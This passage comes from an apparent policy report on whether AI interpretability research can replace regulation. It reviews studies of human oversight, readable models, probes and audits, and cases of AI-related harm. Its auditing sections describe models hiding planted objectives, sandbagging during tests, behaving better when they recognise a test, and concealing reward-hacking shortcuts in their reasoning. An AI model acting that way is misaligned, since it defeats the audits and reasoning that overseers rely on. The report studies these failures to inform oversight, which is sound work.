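Kenny and Shah then gave the system to eight professional claims adjusters. Each classified eight real statements, four of them with the model's verdict shown and the most important sentence highlighted. They took 110 seconds per statement with this help and 123 seconds without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Five adjusters became faster and three became slower. The paper reports a significant difference between these two groups, but they were bound to differ because the researchers had sorted the adjusters by whether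 they sped up.

In this pilot, the task, the users and the explanation all came from a real regulated business. But the adjusters made only one mistake in total, so the pilot could not show whether the highlighted sentences helped them catch errors. It also had no group using the more accurate black box, and a regulator would need that comparison to judge whether readable concepts justify the lost accuracy.

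### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

People often value explanations that do not improve their decisions. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI useful when it showed expert-written explanations adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better. In the first apartment experiment, people expressed more confidence in the simple, visible formula than in the complex black box, but followed both equally closely. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the model's own reasoning among the least helpful aids for understanding how it had reached its answer, yet the reasoning persuaded them more than the answer alone did.

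Public demand for explanations is therefore weak evidence that they prevent harm. It can still be a good reason to provide them, for instance so that a rejected applicant can contest the decision. The experiments in this section gave explanations to the person making the decision, so they do not measure this benefit.

### Where explanations did help

Explanations were most useful when they gave people something to check or a reason for doubt. The note about the unusual apartment and the arguments against the AI's answer in the exam study both did this. Explanations also helped when people could judge the answer themselves. On the book reviews, where most people could recognise the AI's mistakes unaided, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong.

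Warnings about bias may help too. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to decide whether prisoners should get parole. Each made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Decisions with the chart showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than unaided decisions, but were only marginally fairer than those with AI advice alone.

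Parole is a realistic example of a decision governed by law, although the participants were not judges. The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so the charts did not describe any real model's faults. Most of the improvement may have come from the balanced advice, and the rest from a reminder to think about bias.

Some positive results come from tests that were too easy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people more willing to agree with the AI would count as an improvement.

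### What a law can expect of a human overseer

Some laws require that a person oversee an AI system's decisions and be given the information needed to do so. These experiments suggest that this person will miss many errors, with or without an explanation. The problem may grow as AI improves, because people add least when the system is better at the task than they are. Stanovsky and colleagues propose making a human responsible for every high-risk decision. This would make it clear whom to blame, but that person could not be relied on to catch the system's mistakes.

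Overseers also see one case at a time. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's shopping habits lowered the score cannot tell from that file whether the same habits are lowering scores across an ethnic group, but an auditor with thousands of files can. Participants in these experiments could reject a single piece of advice but could not withdraw the model, so even a successful overseer would have corrected one decision without fixing the model. Step 3 therefore needs a way for the loan officer to report problems to someone who can change the system.

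Lawmakers could make oversight more effective by requiring overseers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and by requiring systems to flag unusual cases and give arguments against their own advice. There is still little evidence for any of these measures, so regulators would also need to test the overseers. For example, a bank could slip recommendations it knows are faulty into its loan officers' daily work and report how many the officers reject.

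## Experiments on looking inside AI models

A loan officer who sees one case at a time depends on someone else having examined the model. That examination is step 2 of the substitution argument, and it requires a method that reliably reveals hidden causes of harm. For small models that people can read directly, the main issue is how much accuracy is lost. For large neural networks, researchers have to show that their tools accurately identify what is in the network.

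### Models built to be read

Rudin's case for readable models depends on the kind of data. Tabular data, such as a bank's records of debts and late payments, fit in a spreadsheet, and people use them to predict uncertain events such as a default. Raw data include images and speech. Rudin accepts that complex models do much better than readable ones on raw data but argues that they do no better on tabular data.

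One of Rudin's examples is 2HELPS2B, a score that hospitals use to predict seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists look for certain signs in a recording of the patient's brain activity, add up the points for each and look up the total in a short table of risks. Rudin reports that no black box built from the same data is more accurate. Her index-card example uses loan data from a 2018 competition. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not think an accurate readable model was possible.

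In criminal justice, the best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which can use 137 inputs. Both were right about two-thirds of the time. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret, so a disclosure law could reveal it without any interpretability research.

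Rudin proposed a rule to the US Senate that would bar black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model is possible. It would cover bail, parole and many medical decisions as well as home loans. She would allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or people can easily check its result. Research into readable models would make the rule easier to follow.

### How much accuracy a readable model may lose

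The proposal depends on what "equally accurate" means. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, a philosophy paper on trade-offs in machine learning, gives a definition that a regulator could use. Let L(h) be the error of a model h, and h* the most accurate model available. The set of accurate models contains every h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. Many different models usually fall in this set. If at least one of them is readable, the bank can have accuracy and readability together. A trade-off exists only if none is.

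The choice of ε can decide whether a lender may use a black box. In Blattner and colleagues' trial on credit records, the complex algorithm had an error of 0.0934 and the lender's best five-variable model 0.1103, a difference of about 0.017. Rudin's rule would therefore require the lender to use the simple model if ε were 0.02, but let it keep its black box if ε were 0.01. A weighted sum of all 518 variables would meet the stricter limit, but few people would call it readable. Rudin's algorithms might have found a better small model in the same records, but a lender that prefers its black box has little reason to look for one. A regulator would therefore need to commission its own search or make the lender prove that it had searched properly.

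Some critics of readable models argue that in fields such as medicine, accuracy matters more than understanding. Fazelpour replies that a less accurate model need not lead to less accurate decisions. The outcome that a model predicts may be a poor stand-in for what people care about. The model is also only one part of a process that includes its users and changes over time. Giving up some of a model's accuracy can therefore improve both the decisions and people's understanding of them. For example, a neurologist who sees that a patient's score rests on a misread recording can correct the error.

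Researchers have to test whether this happens in each setting. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the formula were slightly worse at correcting its bad prediction. Fazelpour's argument removes a general objection to readable models, but it does not show that any particular model leads to better decisions.

### Features, probes and circuits

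Readable models are a much weaker option for language. Kenny and Shah's insurance model, which could use only approved concepts to reach a decision, was less accurate than the black box it replaced. Nobody has built a readable substitute for a leading chatbot. Researchers therefore train the network first and then study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for deception, researchers run the model on statements labelled honest or dishonest, record the activations, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They can then calculate the same sum while the model does other tasks. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, the bank's network might contain information about each applicant's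 ethnicity that never affects a score.

Probes find only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. To discover others, researchers could examine individual neurons, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that each neuron contributes to several parts of the computation, depending on the context. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these contributions. It rewrites the activations a as

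a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at the moment. Researchers train the autoencoder to accurately reproduce a while using few features at a time. They then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "refusal".

Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of these feature strengths, and many concern grammar or other things irrelevant to safety. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this number by averaging activations over a whole reply. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the reply 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply out of ten from them only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, so the shorter description lost detail.

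Some researchers think individual neurons are worth studying again. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing its parts and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example from preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

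The researchers traced this to features that detect harm. These features interacted with a refusal feature and turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%. This is much better evidence than a label, because suppressing a feature with no role in the behaviour would be unlikely to improve accuracy. But giving a one-letter answer is far simpler than the long tasks AI agents now carry out.

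### Two credible explanations of one network

Another common test, activation patching, copies the activity of one component from one run of the model into another. Suppose an applicant gets 70 points from the bank's network, but the same applicant with different shopping data gets 50. Researchers run the second file again, this time giving component k the activations it had in the first run. The effect of k is

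Δ(k) = score with k replaced − original score of the second file.

If the score rises to 66, Δ(k) is 16, so this one component recovers 80% of the 20-point difference. Researchers repeat the test for other components to find the circuit. They also have to check that every part of the circuit is necessary, because a component can have a large Δ(k) without being necessary.

The results can depend heavily on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose one component raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 60% for some applicants, while another raises it from 98% to 99% for others. The first effect is ten times as large as the second in probability, but smaller in log-odds, another standard scale (0.41 compared with 0.70).

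*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies with contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods made the results impossible to compare. An inspector who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

The paper calls for shared standards of evidence. Researchers would test an explanation on randomly chosen data as well as favourable examples, and report where it failed. They would also apply their method to a network with scrambled weights, where a sound method should find nothing meaningful. The paper proposes a public platform for failed replications and other results that journals rarely publish. Its guidelines are not meant to be a checklist that certifies a study as correct, because researchers are still working out what good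 practice is.

### Searching for planted faults

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, an auditor looking for a hidden fault does not know in advance which behaviour to explain. Researchers measure how well auditors search by planting a fault in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind on a model they had given a hidden objective. Other researchers have since used the model to compare tools. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, describes an experiment with a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other methods. Unlike the agents in earlier work, they could also find it without access to the training data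 that had caused the misbehaviour. This would matter to an outside inspector, who might have access to a model but not to its training data.

Comparing tools properly takes more than one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

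| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of the target's conversations with another auditing system | 30.9% |
| A control that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

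The best tools did not look inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence when tested separately but still not help the agent. Agents used some tools too little, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to work out what the evidence meant.

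Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. When the model had learned it from example conversations, the tool brought only a modest gain, which largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. Nobody knows which kind of model more closely resembles one that develops a fault by accident.

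The scoring was generous, since the agent had ten guesses and was told that every model had something to find. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might use the same tools better.

### When some of the models are innocent

A real auditor also has to recognise when a model has nothing wrong with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless but had odd habits. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell the two kinds apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes for deception.

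The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing all five.

The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones. Training on a single correct example made the sandbagging models show their full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. A regulator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be might therefore require this training before every test, without first determining whether the model was sandbagging.

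The team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the auditors, so the experiment resembles auditing a dishonest developer more than looking for an accidental fault. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too small a sample to estimate how often such audits fail.

Looking inside a model can still reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it answers questions on the subject badly. Shone and Dunlap examined several models that had been trained to forget in this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who relied on the models' poor answers would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

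### Why leading research teams changed their aims

Several leading researchers no longer aim for full understanding in the near term. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on them. The team had earlier published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

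*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, gives an example that influenced the team. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did suspiciously well in tests for misbehaviour, and researchers wondered whether it had recognised them as tests. They found a pattern of activations associated with being tested and subtracted it. The measured rate of misbehaviour then rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a forum review of the team's plan. The researchers did not need to understand the whole network to learn that the original rate was too low. The 8% is not an exact measure of the model's natural behaviour, since changing activations can disturb a model in other ways.

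The review supports the new approach but objects that the plan does not explain how researchers would notice if the practical tasks they chose as stand-ins for safety no longer reflected it. For instance, a method might keep getting better at finding planted faults without getting better at finding accidental ones.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that the field has had limited practical effect partly because researchers often show that a method works without checking whether something simpler works better. In one benchmark that included this comparison, rewording the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Many studies also use small models and test only next-word prediction. Most methods need direct access to a model's internals, which companies usually withhold for their most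 capable systems.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field to find out whether understanding models makes them safer. They hope it will, because tests of behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only while people are watching. But they consider it unclear whether current methods can catch such failures. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of the research.

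Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that this work has become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read.

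Given this change of aims, a legislature should not expect the tools to produce a complete account of a leading model soon. The change does not mean that these teams have lost faith in the tools, which companies already use in some release decisions.

### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

A model's written reasoning is the easiest part of its working to inspect because it is in ordinary language, but training can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

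Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less.

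If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

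Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic involving the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. Redwood Research warns that the accidents may have hidden misbehaviour in current models, and that later models could inherit the habit if they learn from earlier models' reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning as evidence of safety.

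A law could cause the same problem if regulators fined companies for every suspicious sentence in an AI model's reasoning. Companies would then have a reason to train those sentences away, and the misbehaviour might continue. Lambin and Raizonville's model similarly predicts that firms will make an algorithm harder to understand when inspectors would benefit from understanding it. The risk probably extends to probes, since an AI model trained to pass a probe may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

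### Why a clean result is weak evidence

An auditor who finds a fault can check it. If an agent suspects that a model secretly favours one country, researchers can ask the model about that country, compare the answers with those about others, and suppress the component that seems responsible. An auditor who finds nothing has no specific finding to test, and the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault. Even a correctly labelled feature can fail to activate in some of the cases it is supposed to cover.

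The value of a clean result depends on how many faults the audit would have found. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults, as the best tool in AuditBench did, without ever accusing a sound model. Among models that pass, the share with a fault is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The audit has roughly halved the risk. To reduce it to one in a thousand, the audit would have to find about 99.1% of faults.

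Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some faults are harder to find than others. With ordinary chat alone, the agent in AuditBench found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If audits were independent and each had the overall 64.5% chance of missing a fault, five audits would all miss it about 11% of the time. For deference, the figure would be about 21%. If none of the tools could detect a fault, every audit would miss it.

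### What a licence would have to require

A regulator could still license models based on audits of their internals if it knew the audits' error rates. It would first have to name the faults that the licence covers, since nobody can estimate a detection rate for faults in general. Independent testers would then plant those faults in copies of the model, in several ways, and mix the faulty copies with sound ones. The auditors would have to judge each copy without knowing whether it contained a planted fault.

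To be 95% confident that an audit finds at least 99% of such faults, a regulator would need to see it find about 300 in a row, because an audit with a 99% success rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). No one has run nearly that many tests. AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviours, and the AI Security Institute's auditing game had five models in its main round. Even a perfect record on planted faults would leave some doubt about accidental ones.

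The developer would have to give auditors access to the model's internals and keep the auditors' tools out of training, so that the model did not learn to satisfy them. The regulator would have to repeat the tests for each new generation of models, because a probe or feature that works in one may fail in the next. All of this requires legal powers, so licensing models based on interpretability evidence would initially add to regulation, even if it could later replace some of it.

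Until audits reach that standard, a clean result should not be enough for regulators to grant a licence. A confirmed fault is still a good reason to refuse one or to demand a repair.

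## Cases of harm: would seeing inside have helped?

An audit of a model's internals can prevent harm only when the cause lies inside the model and nobody has seen it yet. This is an assumption in step 1 of the substitution argument, and recorded cases can be used to test it if enough is known about what caused the harm, who knew, and who could have stopped it.

### A formula that anyone could read

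From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The scheme compared two sets of records and did some arithmetic, so it was not AI in the modern sense.

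Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the Robodebt scheme used income for the whole year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme spread many people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and based their debts on the difference between this average and the income they had reported while on benefits.

Some invented figures show how this creates a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. A student works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights the student earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives the full benefit. The year's income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore calculates a debt of

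13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200.

The student owes nothing. Averaging can also miss a real debt. Someone who hid earnings of A$2,000 in each of two fortnights, and earned nothing else all year, was overpaid A$1,200. But their income averages about A$154 a fortnight, below the A$200 limit, so the method shows no debt.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. According to an article in Austaxpolicy, students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

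Many people noticed the problem. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, warned about averaging in 2017. Government officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. The scheme also continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called averaging "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

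Interpretability research could not have helped, because the people in charge could already read the whole formula. A new ban would also have added little, since the calculation was already unlawful. Australia lacked a quick way to enforce the law across the whole scheme. Tribunals could cancel one person's debt, but their decisions did not bind the department in other cases. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court ruling in 2019.

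Disclosure might have ended it sooner. If the government had published its legal advice, people with debts could have used it in court years earlier. But officials already knew what the advice said, so disclosing it would have required no research into how a system works.

### When secrecy is part of the wrong

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined data from several public bodies and picked out people who seemed likely to be breaking the rules. In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). One reason was that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (quoted in Bouter, 2020).

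The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly so that people could not adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check whether the system discriminated. Privacy First, a campaign group that took part in the case, says several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal.

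The SyRI case supports making transparency a legal duty, but it gives little support to the substitution argument, because better research tools do not help much when a system's owner refuses access to it. The government could have told the court how SyRI worked and chose not to. COMPAS, a score used in American courts, is similarly opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret.

The childcare benefits scandal, also in the Netherlands, did far more damage. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of benefits. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that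 using nationality in this way was discriminatory and unlawful.

Here the opacity was partly technical. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked a flagged application did not know why the model had flagged it. An explanation might have alerted them to the role of nationality. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, however, clinicians who saw heatmaps from a biased model mostly failed to correct for the bias. The people who built the model that flagged applications had chosen nationality as an input, so they did not need an explanation.

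Much of the harm also had nothing to do with the model. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. A special anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. One of the authority's lawyers warned in 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly, but her superiors did not act. A fully readable model would have changed none of this. A rule against using nationality, with regular inspections, would have removed one source of discrimination, but the parents also needed a law that made repayments proportionate to the error.

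### Tools that do what their users want

In September 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local boys had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nude images. The youngest girl was 11. A juvenile court later put 15 minors on probation for a year. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that offered such tools. The sites had received 200 million visits in six months.

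Nudifying apps do what their makers advertise and their users want, so there is no hidden fault to find, and the girls in the photographs bear the harm. An engineer who understood every computation in the image model would be no closer to preventing the harm, and could use that knowledge to make the images more convincing. Testing and certification also achieve little, because a more reliable app is a more effective tool for abuse. A ban is the natural response when a product has no legitimate use worth protecting, and the EU has chosen one for nudifying tools. It can remove the websites and apps that make the abuse easy, though it can't stop everyone who runs a freely available image model on a home computer.

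General-purpose tools are different because most people use them for other things. In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Some of the images showed children. After protests from the public and several governments, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people in this way.

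Interpretability can help a company that wants to prevent such misuse, because a probe on the model's activations might recognise a forbidden request worded to get past an ordinary filter. But many of the requests to Grok were in plain language and the results appeared in public, so xAI did not need a probe to discover them. The company lacked a reason to act quickly, which is step 4 of the argument. A legal duty to block sexual images of real people would have given it that reason without taking the whole chatbot off the market.

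### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of civilians killed at 156, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media have reported 168. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

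Only one official investigation has published findings. In September 2026, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government did not answer the mission's requests for information.

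The Pentagon has investigated too, but by 26 November it had not released its findings. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the 3 November elections. The explanations below therefore come from officials and other sources who spoke to the press, and the full report may contradict them.

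Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The building had once belonged to a military site. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, explains that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes a similar account to the Los Angeles Times.

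The accounts disagree about how the school became a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who think the school was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts mention out-of-date records.

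A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Yet some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. If so, they relied on a check that nobody was carrying out. A clear statement of what the software did and did not check could have corrected that belief without any research into its models.

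If the press accounts are right, the most direct safeguard would have been a rule against approving a strike on a fixed target without comparing recent images with older ones. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target in the day or two before the strike, and could have asked for computer vision software to search for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did.

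A ban on AI in targeting is harder to assess. It would not have corrected the records, and militaries made such errors before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But a ban might have slowed the campaign and left more time for each decision. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, warns that operators now have very little time to review what the systems recommend. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

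### Faults that nobody had noticed

In other cases the cause was hidden. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with records from a large hospital. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

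The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

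This case fits the substitution argument well. Nobody seems to have intended the harm or known about it, and the researchers found a specific cause. They told the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with them on a version that also predicted illness and reduced the measured bias by 84%. The company began this work without a court order, although New York regulators later asked its owner either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

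But the researchers needed only the algorithm's scores, the patients' health records and the knowledge that the algorithm predicted costs. They did not need to trace its computations. Most outsiders cannot get this information, and a law giving auditors access to it would probably expose more faults of this kind than better interpretability tools would.

In an older case, reading a model revealed a flaw that could have harmed patients. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent future asthma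 patients home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they could not see. Removing asthma from the network's inputs would not have dealt with similar patterns that nobody had found. Reading a model exposed the fault before it hurt anyone. The people who found it knew enough medicine to recognise that the rule was dangerous, and they were able and willing to act.

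### Sorting the cases by cause

These cases have five kinds of cause. Some systems contain a fault nobody has seen, and some are built for a harmful purpose. Sometimes people rely on bad data, and sometimes an institution ignores warnings or breaks its own rules. In other cases, somebody misuses a generally useful system to cause harm.

| Case | Main cause | Who could see the cause at the time | What would most likely have prevented the harm |
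|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Institution | Officials, tribunals and outside experts | Faster enforcement of existing law |
| SyRI | Institution | The government, but not the people it scored | A duty to disclose how the system worked, and limits on combining data |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Institution, with a discriminatory model | Tax officials, but not parents | A fairer repayment law and an enforced ban on using nationality |
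| Nudifying apps | Harmful purpose | Everyone | A ban on the product |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Misuse | The company and the public | A duty to block such requests |
| Minab, on press accounts | Bad data and institution | An analyst in 2019 | A compulsory check against recent images |
| Hospital care algorithm | Hidden fault | Apparently nobody | An audit comparing scores with patients' health |
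| Pneumonia model | Hidden fault | Nobody, until researchers read a simpler model | A readable model, as happened |

The last column contains judgements about what would have happened, and some are firmer than others. Reading Robodebt's formula would almost certainly not have stopped the scheme, because many people did read it. It is much less certain that a compulsory image check would have saved the school in Minab, because hurried reviewers might have missed the changes.

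Step 1 clearly holds only for the hospital algorithm and the pneumonia model, and partly for the childcare benefits model. The other cases refute the claim that AI causes harm mainly because nobody understands it, if that claim is meant to cover every kind of AI. They also show that any single strategy would leave some serious harms unaddressed. A ban suits the nudifying apps but would have deprived hospitals of a useful algorithm that its makers could repair.

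### What the cases cannot show about frequency

These eight cases are well known because courts, journalists or researchers examined them, so we can't infer from the two or three with hidden faults that about a third of all harm from AI has a hidden cause. Many involve public bodies, partly because a government can be forced to hand over its files. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt received more than 958,000 documents, whereas a private lender's mistakes may never become public.

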